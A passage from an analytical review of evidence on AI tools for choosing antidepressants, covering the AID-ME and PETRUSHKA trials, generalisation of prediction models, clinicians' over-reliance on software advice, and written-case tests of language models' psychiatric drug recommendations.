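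Researchers cannot observe *h* directly, because nobody takes two drugs for the same episode under the same conditions. Instead, they take the patients for whom the model recommends drug A and compare those randomly assigned to A with those randomly assigned to B. Such comparisons need large trials, because detecting a difference in drug effect between two equally sized groups of patients takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

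Some researchers estimate the difference between two drugs directly. *Precision Mental Health* (2025) does this for duloxetine and vortioxetine and applies the method to the records of 2,172 patients at Duke, a US health system. The analysis does not use data on which of the two drugs those patients took, so it does not test whether following the estimates would have helped them.

In *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 19 studies of models that covered at least two drug treatments. Most did not formally distinguish features that predict recovery on any drug from features that predict a better result on one drug than another. Only the AID-ME model produced comparable probabilities for several drugs from a single system. The other studies trained a separate model for each drug or sorted patients into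 subtypes, and a difference between the predictions of two separately trained models may be noise.

There is some evidence that *h* is not zero, though it comes from a study of only 430 patients. Iniesta, Hodgson and colleagues (2018), in *Antidepressant drug-specific prediction of depression treatment outcomes from genetic and clinical variables*, built one model for escitalopram and another for nortriptyline, an older antidepressant of a different class. Each model reached an AUC of 0.77 on its own drug. When the researchers applied each model to the other drug, the AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so the models had probably learned something specific to each drug.

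Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, found the reverse for two drugs of the same class. A model trained on patients taking sertraline in one trial predicted response to escitalopram in another better than chance. This is encouraging for predicting recovery but discouraging for choosing between the two drugs, since it suggests that much the same patients do well on both.

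Zhukovsky and colleagues' predictions also improved when they replaced patients' initial depression scores with those from week two. For the model using clinical data alone, the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.68. By week two the patient is already taking a drug, so this kind of prediction could help a doctor decide whether to continue that drug or switch, which may be easier than predicting which drug to start.

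### How accurate the AID-ME model is

The AID-ME model reached an AUC of 0.65 on the 875 test patients, exactly the minimum its developers had set in advance. It classified 60% of patients correctly, while always predicting no remission would have been correct for the 57% who did not reach it. When the model predicted remission, it was right about 55% of the time, judging by its sensitivity and specificity (the paper's table seems to have two of the related figures swapped).

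The probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 40% chance of recovery, roughly 40% recovered. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was 3.4 percentage points. Calibration matters when a doctor tells a patient the numbers, and He and colleagues found that almost no other study reported it. However, a model that gave everyone the average chance of 43% would also be well calibrated, so good calibration is not evidence that the ranking is right.

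For the typical patient, the model's predictions for the best and worst of the ten treatments differed by only 10.8 percentage points, so an error of a few points could reorder much of the list.

Benrimoh and colleagues estimate that following the model would raise the remission rate from about 44% to 54%. One of their two methods averages the highest of each patient's ten predictions across patients. This assumes that the predictions are correct, but the highest of ten uncertain predictions tends to be too high. For the other method, they looked at patients who happened to receive the drug the model would have chosen, 55% of whom recovered. This is better evidence because it uses real outcomes, but the patients came from the data used to train and tune the model.

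A more basic problem is that both methods compared the model with random allocation among the ten treatments, which no doctor practises. The model usually ranked escitalopram first, and the developers acknowledge that much of the predicted gain comes from this. It would be fairer to compare the model with giving everyone escitalopram unless there was a reason not to. If that simple rule did as well, the questionnaire would not improve the first choice, though the model might still help patients who could not take escitalopram.

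Even escitalopram's lead is uncertain. Most of the original studies assigned drugs at random, but pooling them partly undoes the randomization, because a drug's remission rate then also reflects the patients and clinics in the trials that tested it. The developers point out that earlier meta-analyses also ranked escitalopram highly, which is somewhat reassuring.

The developers checked for bias by comparing predicted and actual remission rates by age, sex and race, and found no sizeable group for which the model's predictions were too low. The test group included only 57 patients of African descent and 22 Hispanic patients, so the check could have missed a fairly large error. It also measured average remission in each group (*f*), so it could not show whether the drug rankings were equally good for everyone.

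### Whether predictions hold up elsewhere

The 875 test patients came from the same trials as the training patients, but a clinic considering the software needs to know how well it works for patients from elsewhere. An influential study of antipsychotics gave reason for pessimism. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from 1,513 patients with schizophrenia in five international trials to build models that predict remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of remissions and non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

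| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients used to build it | 0.72 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients in a fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Of the 20 tests that applied a model from one trial to another, only three beat chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the patients differed too much between trials, that the trials had not recorded the right information, or that outcomes depended on local circumstances. The trials were carefully run and used the same rating scale, so predicting outcomes in ordinary clinics would presumably have been even harder.

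Later work makes this result look less conclusive. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, suspected that Chekroud's team had used too many irrelevant predictors. With 217 predictors and fewer than 1,500 patients, a model can easily fit coincidences in the data. Hieronymus and colleagues used 33 predictors, mostly scores on a standard symptom scale, and then added 184 columns of random numbers to bring the total to 217. The random columns cut balanced accuracy from 0.58 to 0.54, about what Chekroud and colleagues had found.

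Using 18 trials and no added noise, Hieronymus and colleagues reached 0.63, and 0.68 on three trials not used to train the model. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports similar results for patients with established schizophrenia and patients with a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on either group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66%.

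Prediction across trials therefore seems possible, but a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 misclassifies about a third of patients. These models also predict who will recover, not which drug would work best for a patient. Much of the recovery in the 18 trials had to do with things other than the drug. Among patients who stayed for four weeks, 36% of those taking an antipsychotic reached remission, compared with 31% of those taking a placebo.

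Models for choosing an antidepressant show the same drop in accuracy, with exceptions. Only seven of the 19 studies that He and colleagues reviewed tested a model on outside data. One model's balanced accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, though another study's results held up well in independent trials. The highest accuracy figures, some above 90%, came mainly from small studies that used brain scans or brain-wave recordings and had no outside test. The largest study, with 77,226 patients, reported an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.66 across sites. A hospital should give little weight to a developer's accuracy figure unless it comes from patients at a site that supplied no training data.

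### The AID-ME trial

A model with modest accuracy could still help patients, and a trial can test whether it does. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (2025), Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States. The active group received the full software, while the control group received training in the same treatment guidelines and their patients' questionnaire results as PDFs. Neither the patients nor the raters who scored their depression after up to 12 weeks knew which group the patients were in.

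The trial stopped early because pandemic delays had used up its funding. The analysis included 61 patients. In the active group, 12 of 42 (29%) reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group. Depression scores fell by an average of 12.0 points in the active group and 4.9 in the control group, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The researchers tested the remission result with Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers. It asks how often chance alone would produce such a lopsided split if the software made no difference. With 12 remissions among 61 patients, the probability that all 12 fall in the group of 42 is

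C(42, 12) / C(61, 12) ≈ 0.006

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients from *n*. Adding the equally unlikely splits in the other direction gives *p* = 0.012, as the authors report. Recalculating the test with one or two remissions in the control group shows how fragile this is.

| Remissions in the control group | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|
| 0 of 19 (the actual result) | 0.012 |
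| 1 of 19 | 0.047 |
| 2 of 19 | 0.19 |

One remission in the control group would have left the result barely significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and two would have made it nonsignificant. The researchers cite remission rates of 10% to 11% in similar patients, so they would have expected about two in a group of 19. At a true rate of 10%, a group that size would have no remissions about 14% of the time, so the control group may have had none by chance.

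Dropouts are a smaller worry. If all 74 eligible patients are counted, and those without follow-up scores are treated as not recovered, 12 of 53 patients recovered in the software group and 0 of 21 in the other, and *p* is still about 0.015. Recruitment is more troubling, because clinicians knew their group before they recruited anyone, and those with the software enrolled 53 patients while the others enrolled 21. The authors concede that clinicians with the new tool may have been more motivated, which could have affected whom they enrolled and how hard they worked. Fisher's test also treats patients as independent, although some shared a doctor.

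Even if the benefit is real, the trial cannot show that the AI caused it. Only the active group received the AI's ranking, but only that group also received a rule-based module that turned the guidelines into advice for each visit, based on the patient's latest scores. The researchers also reminded clinicians in the active group to log in at every visit, while control clinicians could ignore the PDFs. To isolate the AI's effect, the trial would have needed a third group with the guideline module and no ranking.

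The guideline module may have mattered more than the AI, judging by how often clinicians used each. 67% of clinicians opened the AI's results at the first visit, 7% did at the second, and almost none did after that. This drop was largely by design, since the AI was meant for the initial choice. Clinicians used the guideline module throughout, with 80% opening it at the second visit and 47% at the last. Raising a dose on time or switching drugs after a month without benefit could plausibly account for much of the improvement. A good first choice could too, and the trial provides no way to separate these effects.

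Many of AID-ME's authors worked for Aifred Health or held shares in it, and they call for independent researchers to repeat the trial with more patients. Until that happens, the trial is weak evidence that the whole package works and almost no evidence that the ranking does.

### PETRUSHKA and patients' preferences

Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues report a larger and better test, the PETRUSHKA trial, in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026). They randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to either an antidepressant chosen with the tool or usual care.

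The tool estimates how well each drug is likely to work from the patient's demographics, symptom severity, medical conditions, past antidepressant use and any childhood maltreatment. It then combines these estimates with the patient's preferences about side effects. In effect, the patient helps decide how much weight to give side effects, which AID-ME does not consider. *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) describes the output as three preferred drugs, from which the clinician and patient choose together.

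After eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients in the PETRUSHKA group (17%) had stopped the prescribed drug, compared with 69 of 252 in usual care (27%). For about every ten patients who used the tool, one fewer stopped. Roughly six of the ten percentage points came from fewer people stopping because of adverse events, as one would expect if asking about side effects helped.

The tool greatly changed what doctors prescribed. In usual care, 52% of patients received sertraline, and citalopram and fluoxetine were the next most common drugs. In the PETRUSHKA group, mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine each went to between 24% and 29% of patients. This raises the same question as AID-ME's tendency to recommend escitalopram. Patients may have stayed on their drugs because the tool matched each of them well, or because those three drugs are easier for most people to tolerate than sertraline. A trial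 that gave the control group a simple choice among the same three drugs would help settle this.

The evidence that patients felt better is much weaker. Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, was 7.1 in the PETRUSHKA group and 9.2 in the usual-care group, with an adjusted difference of 1.9 points. But only 129 patients in each group supplied a score, fewer than half of those randomised. If the missing patients did equally well in both groups, the difference across all patients would shrink to about 0.9 points.

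Patients also knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug, and people who feel listened to may rate their mood more generously. Psychiatric News Alert reports that assessors who did not know which group each patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. The abstract lists the lack of double blinding and the missing data as limitations. The trial probably shows a real difference in stopping but does not prove one in mood.

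### Staying on a drug as a measure of benefit

Whether patients continue taking a drug is a useful outcome to measure because it is easy to record, it matters to patients, and an antidepressant cannot help someone who stopped taking it in the second week. It also reflects both benefit and side effects, since patients can weigh the two when deciding whether to continue.

But people continue taking a drug for many reasons. Someone may keep taking one that does nothing because she hopes it will start to work, because missing a dose makes her feel ill, or because she helped to choose it and doesn't want to have been wrong. Stopping can also be the right decision for a patient with bad side effects or a mistaken diagnosis. In an open trial like PETRUSHKA, the conversation about preferences could itself encourage people to continue. That may be a good thing, but a leaflet might have the same effect.

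The problem is worse when developers use continuation to train a model. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes an antidepressant decision aid built from the health records of 58,446 people with depression. Patients counted as having responded if they took a drug for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another antidepressant. A man who felt no better but never went back to his doctor would meet that definition. The definition is understandable because health records seldom contain regular depression scores, but a model trained on it learns to predict which drugs people keep taking rather than which drugs help them.

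When care-home staff hand out the tablets, a resident's continued use of an antidepressant is almost no evidence that it helps, so an audit of a system that covers such patients should not count continuation as success.

### Simon's commentary and gene-guided prescribing

The psychiatrist Gregory Simon, of the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, wrote a commentary published with the PETRUSHKA trial in JAMA. According to Psychiatric Times, he described earlier research on personalising depression treatment as "decades of disappointment", because symptoms, genes and brain scans had not reliably predicted who would respond to which drug. He pointed out several weaknesses in the trial's methods but supported its approach, because asking about preferences adds little cost or delay. This seems the right way to weigh the evidence, since a cheap intervention that follows patients'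 wishes needs less proof than an expensive one that is supposed to choose better than they would.

Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge the trial's limitations but argue that the tool fits a broader move towards including patients' perspectives in their care, which may improve care and reduce costs. In an interview for HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), Cipriani named external validity as the main challenge and cautioned people "not to trust automatically any kind of tool". He also hopes to add genetic and imaging data later. Simon's history gives little reason to expect these data to help much, and adding them would remove the low cost that makes the present version attractive.

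Simon and the PETRUSHKA trial paper both suggest that the tool helps family doctors more than psychiatrists, who already know more of the drugs. In primary care, 16% of patients stopped their drug with the tool, against 28% in usual care. There was no clear difference among psychiatrists' patients, but subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 of them. Of these, 5 of 15 stopped with the tool and 3 of 18 without it, which is too few patients to show whether psychiatrists benefit.

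Gene-guided prescribing is the best-known alternative. A laboratory tests genes that affect, for example, how fast the body breaks down a drug, and its report identifies drugs that may reach unusually high or low levels in that patient. In PRIME Care, a large randomised trial among US veterans with depression published in JAMA in 2022, doctors who received these reports prescribed fewer drugs with predicted gene interactions. The effect on remission was small and did not last to 24 weeks. Since a tool can change prescriptions much more easily than it can improve patients' outcomes, the striking shift away from sertraline in PETRUSHKA is not in itself a benefit.

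### Harms and patients that the trials could not cover

Neither AID-ME nor PETRUSHKA could detect rare harms. In AID-ME, three serious adverse events occurred among 48 patients in the active group and none among 19 in the control group. Site investigators judged that the software had caused none of the three. These numbers are too small to support any conclusion, and the overall rate of adverse events was lower with the software. In PETRUSHKA, the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool or to the drugs chosen with it.

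As a rule of thumb, if an event happens to none of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. That upper limit would be 6% for the 48 patients in AID-ME's active group and about 1% for the 271 people assigned to PETRUSHKA. For suicide attempts, even 1% is far too high to be reassuring. A trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase in the rate of a serious event from 0.5% to 1%.

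These trials could not assess outcomes such as suicide attempts, mania in people with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, dangerous heart rhythms, serious bleeding and severe drops in blood sodium. The warning about suicidal thoughts applies mainly to people under 25, and only about a quarter of PETRUSHKA's participants were 25 or younger. Both trials were also too short to show what happens when people try to stop after years of treatment.

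Software can also cause harm through ordinary mistakes. A published screenshot of the AID-ME system lists duloxetine under the wrong drug class, an error the developers knew about and intended to fix. Nothing suggests that it hurt anyone, but automation bias could lead a busy doctor to accept a similar mistake about a dose. Monitoring the software after release, and counting all patients treated as well as reported problems, would be more likely to catch such errors than another trial of a few hundred people.

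The developers sensibly had the AI rank only established first-line treatments, so that a wrong ranking would still lead to a reasonable drug. A system that ranked antipsychotics or lithium would not have this protection, because a poor choice among those drugs can do lasting harm.

The trials also left out many of the patients who most need protection. AID-ME excluded people who were under 18, had bipolar disorder, were too unwell for safe outpatient care, could not use the software (because of severe cognitive impairment, for example), or were unable or unwilling to give informed consent. PETRUSHKA accepted only people aged 18 to 74 who agreed to take a single antidepressant. This ruled out most care-home residents, because of their age, and anyone whose doctor wanted to combine drugs.

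Both trials deliberately excluded people who could not consent. There are good ethical reasons for doing this in an early trial, but it means that neither trial supports using these tools for such patients, including those in care homes. A tool that depends on asking patients what they would rather avoid also has no obvious way to work for someone who cannot answer. A relative could answer instead, but nobody has tested whether relatives make the choices the patient would have made.

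## Experiments with written cases: clinicians following advice, language models giving it

The AID-ME trial could not separate the effect of its AI ranking from that of the other help its clinicians received. Experiments with written cases can separate such effects. Researchers invent a patient, ask experts which treatments would suit that patient well or badly, and then change one element at a time, such as the advice a doctor sees or the patient's race. With everything else fixed, a difference in the doctors' or language models' answers comes from that change or from chance. Researchers can also test dangerous advice without anybody taking the wrong drug.

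Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Nobody examines the patient, who cannot mention a forgotten side effect, object to the drug or come back three weeks later feeling worse. Whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts matter, which is often the hardest part of a real consultation. The reference answer may also be unreliable, because psychiatrists disagree about drugs. Written cases are therefore good for showing that advice changes decisions, but are of little use for estimating how many patients it would help or harm.

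### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 17 short cases of depression to each of 220 US clinicians, 195 of whom were psychiatrists. Five cases came with no advice, eight with good advice and four with bad advice. The researchers made up the advice but presented it as machine-learning output. For each patient, five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choices, and clinicians scored the points for the drug they picked. One patient had heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and the bad advice was to prescribe venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure further.

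| Advice shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Good | 0.384 |
| Bad | 0.299 |

Bad advice lowered the score by 0.058, equivalent to about six in every hundred clinicians switching from a best choice to a worst one. Good advice raised it by 0.027, which could be due to chance. Clinicians saw two good recommendations for each bad one, so the effects cancelled out, and the average score with advice was 0.356. On these figures, software would have to give good advice more than about two-thirds of the time to help. If it did so nine times out of ten, the average gain would be only about 0.02.

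Some of the advice came with an explanation. One type listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly driven the recommendation, much as AID-ME displays the answers that most influenced each prediction. Another gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A placebo version said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. None of these explanations made good advice significantly more useful. Bad advice with the list of facts produced the lowest score, 0.262, and was the only version significantly worse than no advice. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that explanations help doctors spot mistakes, but it does not prove that they do harm, because this score was not significantly worse than the score for bad advice without an explanation (0.298).

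Clinicians rated bad advice as slightly less helpful than good advice, but they were about as confident in their choices after bad advice as after good. A doctor who has been misled may therefore feel no need for a second opinion.

Some of the results are odd. The average score without advice was below what a clinician would get by always picking a "fair" drug, so either these psychiatrists chose poorly or the specialists' ratings were idiosyncratic. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, against 34% of those with no familiarity. This could reflect healthy scepticism, but 5% is also close to the 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs, and clinicians who reported more familiarity also made worse choices. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and paid with a $20 gift card, so some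 participants may have answered without paying attention. If so, the effect on attentive clinicians could be larger than the averages suggest.

### Distrust of AI does not prevent its influence

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) measured distrust of AI among 83 Canadian psychiatrists and residents (doctors training in psychiatry). Participants read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. All participants read the same text, but the researchers told half of them that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations and the other half that the patient's psychiatrist had written them.

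Participants rated correct recommendations at 3.61 out of 5 when they believed a psychiatrist had written them and 3.13 when they believed AI had. Incorrect recommendations scored 1.86 and 1.75, a difference that could be due to chance. The test of whether the label's effect depended on the quality of the advice fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.079), so the results don't establish that the label matters only when advice is good. The comparison also favoured the human, since a treating psychiatrist knows the patient.

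The wrong recommendations, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working, were fairly easy to spot. The wrong summaries, which left out side effects and major stresses in the patient's life, were apparently harder to catch. Their average rating was 2.95, compared with 3.60 for the correct ones. This matters for tools that condense long records for prescribers, who can question a bad recommendation but may never learn about a side effect that the summary omitted.

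Maslej and colleagues asked clinicians to rate advice but not to prescribe, so they could not tell whether low-rated advice still affected treatment. Jacobs and colleagues' results suggest that it can. A hospital should therefore not assume that doctors who report scepticism of AI in a survey will resist AI errors.

Doctors' reports of being influenced are unreliable too. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) had 22 physicians choose an antidepressant for three invented patients, before and after using a prototype tool. One version of the tool showed only the chances of remission and side effects, another ranked the drugs using weights set by experts, and a third let physicians set the weights with sliders. Physicians found the sliders the most useful, and one psychiatrist objected that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical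 work that psychiatrists should be doing". Under the consent argument, the patient would do at least part of that work.

The percentages in the paper imply that physicians changed their first choice in 6 of 18 cases with the sliders, 5 of 19 with the bare probabilities and 3 of 19 with the fixed weights. These numbers are too small to rank the three designs, and without a reference answer the study can't show whether the changes were improvements. The physicians reported changing their choice in 33 of 66 cases, but the tool recorded only 14 changes in the 56 cases where it had a first choice. Even if they had changed their choice in all ten remaining cases, the total would be 24. An audit should therefore compare recorded choices instead of asking doctors whether the software influenced them.

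### Doctors using language models

The most informative recent experiment comes from dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. It ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model whose weights are public. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the system's answer and sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

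The researchers also asked the doctors whether at least one citation supported the system's answer. The table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only the system was right at first.

| First answers | What the doctor did | Citation seemed to support the system | No citation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
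| Doctor right, system wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors resisted nearly all wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but they gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to back the wrong one. The groups are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so someone already inclined to believe an answer may have read its sources generously. An experiment that assigned misleading citations at random would show whether the citations changed doctors' answers. Still, the result fits those of Jacobs and colleagues, since in both experiments doctors did worst when wrong advice came with an easily understood reason.

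The format of the advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, compared a model's standard answer with a list of possible diagnoses and with step-by-step reasoning. When the top diagnosis was wrong, doctors who saw the list followed it in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. The figures were 25% and 31% with the standard answer, and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. The model may have made different mistakes in each format, so format may not explain all of the difference. The result is worrying for prescribing because tools for choosing an antidepressant usually present a list.

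Doctors may also become less careful once they trust the software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

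These effects are far larger than those in the antidepressant experiment. One plausible reason is that Jacobs and colleagues attributed each recommendation to a different model, so clinicians had no chance to learn to trust one. Software in daily use is more like the mammogram system, because it is usually right and its users know it. Psychiatrists may also be slower than other doctors to discover the software's mistakes, since a poorly chosen antidepressant looks much like a well-chosen one for the first few weeks. According to the review, none of its studies directly tested whether the fluent prose of language models makes automation bias worse.

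Other experiments found that doctors made too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and cites recent work suggesting that training doctors to use AI increases the benefit.

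A randomised trial in real clinics provides some counter-evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classification program could not distinguish notes written by doctors with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and treatment plans did not differ detectably between the groups. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But doctors who used their own judgment in most cases and deferred to the chatbot in the few where it was wrong would produce much the same notes, so the trial does not rule out the problem that Chanda and colleagues found.

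### What a clinician's final decision can catch

None of these experiments on doctors using language models involved psychiatric drugs, and psychiatrists choosing a treatment may behave differently from dermatologists answering exam questions. The results still suggest that requiring a clinician to make the final decision stops some of the software's mistakes but lets many through.

Suppose software gives bad advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and doctors working alone would have chosen well in 70 of those 100. If the advice did not affect their judgement, they would choose badly in the other 30. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, however, doctors who were right at first kept their answer in only 31 of 48 cases (65%) when the system was wrong. At that rate, they would choose well in about 45 of the 100 cases, and about 55 patients would get a poor drug. All the figures except the experimental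 result are invented, but whenever doctors see the software's advice, their check is not independent of it. A regulator who multiplies the two error rates together will therefore overestimate the safety of the combination.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a set of interviews with German trainees in general practice, suggests that people can easily miss a language model's influence on their decisions. Most of the trainees insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three recalled cases in which a model had come close to influencing them strongly.

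One proposed remedy is to have doctors record their own choice before they see the software's. Maslej and colleagues note that such "cognitive forcing" has reduced over-reliance on wrong advice in other settings, though its effect in psychiatry is unknown. Chanda and colleagues' doctors, however, recorded their own answers first and still abandoned a third of the correct ones when the system was wrong. Even so, recording the first choice lets an auditor count how often doctors changed their minds for better or worse after seeing the advice, which a signature on the final prescription would not show. Similarly, if physicians who review renewals in Utah see the software's decision before making their own, their agreement is weaker evidence that the software was right.

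Citations and explanations still help doctors accept good advice and let a careful reader check the advice. But a vendor should not present them as protection against bad advice without testing them on cases where the advice is wrong.

### Language models choosing drugs for bipolar depression

Researchers also use written cases to test language models directly. Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, wrote 50 cases and asked three experts to name the five best and five worst next drugs for each. They gave each case 20 times to OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and asked for its five best options. In half of the experiment, the prompt included an extract from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' treatment guideline.

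| Who chose | Ranked the experts' top drug first | Included at least one poor drug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 23.4% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with the guideline | 50.8% | 12.0% |
| 27 community clinicians | 23.1% | 24.4% |

With the guideline, the model found the best drug more than twice as often. The guideline did not reduce the share of answers that included a poor drug, although no answer now included two. A developer who reported only the first column would therefore leave out how often the model suggested a poor drug, which matters most for safety. GPT-4 did worse in the earlier test on antidepressants, where 48% of its answers included at least one poor or contraindicated drug, but that test used different cases.

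The reference answers call for caution because the experts agreed with one another only slightly, with kappa scores between 0.10 and 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The guided model's agreement with their combined view was 0.31. With so little agreement among specialists, failing to match their top choice is weak evidence of bad prescribing. A drug counted as poor if any one of the three experts listed it as poor, so some "poor" choices may have been defensible. A score for contraindicated drugs would be more convincing if it counted only drugs that all the experts agreed were contraindicated.

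GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its scores should not be used to judge current models. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* also reports good results for systems that look up psychiatric drug information before answering, especially those built on GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

### The same patient described by a doctor, a relative or the patient

The broadest recent test does not use a reference answer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 19 psychiatric cases to 41 models in November 2026 or shortly before. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers wrote three versions of each case, in the voices of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. They followed each with an open question ("What would you recommend?") or one about a specific kind of treatment,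 such as medication, and collected 35,055 answers. In a separate part, 29 of the models rated 139 psychiatric drugs as a first choice for each case, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent).

The models generally recommended what they rated highly, and they mostly avoided suggesting treatment for people who didn't need it. For a case of ordinary stress, they suggested an average of 1.6 interventions of any kind in answer to the open question, compared with 11.8 across all cases. They rated "no medication" above 2.6 for that patient. These results are reassuring for anyone worried that chatbots will recommend drugs to people under ordinary stress.

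The models also nearly always warned about riskier drugs. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine for generalised anxiety, 539 included a dependence warning, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. The two exceptions came from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models. The researchers found the warnings by searching for keywords, so the count does not show whether a reader would notice or understand them.

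The answers differed greatly depending on who was asking, for example when the question was about binge-eating disorder. The table gives the share of answers that recommended lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only drug with US approval for this condition.

| Who asked | Open question | Question about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Caregiver | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

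Part of the gap could reflect the wording, because the clinician's version named the disorder and the patient's only described bingeing. The wording cannot explain most of the gap, since the models readily named the drug when patients asked about medication. Twenty of the rated models never recommended the drug to patients in answer to the open question, yet they gave it an average rating of +2.2 for the patient's version of the case.

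It is debatable whether this reticence protects patients. A patient who never hears of the only approved drug cannot choose it, which is a loss under the consent argument. But someone who types that they binge four nights a week may not mention that they also make themselves vomit. The models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, so recommending it safely depends on a diagnosis that a short message may not support. A reasonable answer would tell the patient that an approved drug exists, that it is dangerous in some similar conditions, and what a prescriber needs to check. Many models already come close to this when asked about medication. Of 265 mentions to patients and caregivers, 191 referred to a prescriber and four gave a dose.

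Models also made weaker suggestions when asked about a particular kind of treatment. Of the 239 treatments they commonly recommended in answer to the open question, 8 had an average rating below zero, compared with 136 of 777 for the specific questions. More than half of those 136 were procedures such as brain stimulation, and the models usually attached conditions, for example that other treatments should have failed first. Still, a patient who asks "are there any meds you would recommend for me?" is likely to hear about more drugs than one who asks what to do.

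Flathers and colleagues sent each question as a single message, without the hidden instructions, memory or web search that consumer chatbots add, so members of the public may get different answers. Only five of the 41 models came in a dated version that the researchers could hold constant, and developers can update some of the others without notice. The paper cites another 2026 study by Perlis, in which a model's advice on treating depression shifted even though its parameters and the prompt had stayed the same. A clinic that tests a model once and relies on the score for a year is therefore taking a risk, and rerunning a fixed set of cases every month would take little effort.

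### Changing only the patient's race, sex or income

Written cases are useful for studying bias because researchers can give a model the same case twice with one word changed. In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), Bouguettaya and colleagues gave ten cases covering five diagnoses to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and NewMes-15, a smaller medical model. One version of each case left out the patient's race, another implied it, and a third stated that the patient was African American. A clinical neuropsychologist and a social psychologist scored the answers for bias from 0 to 3.

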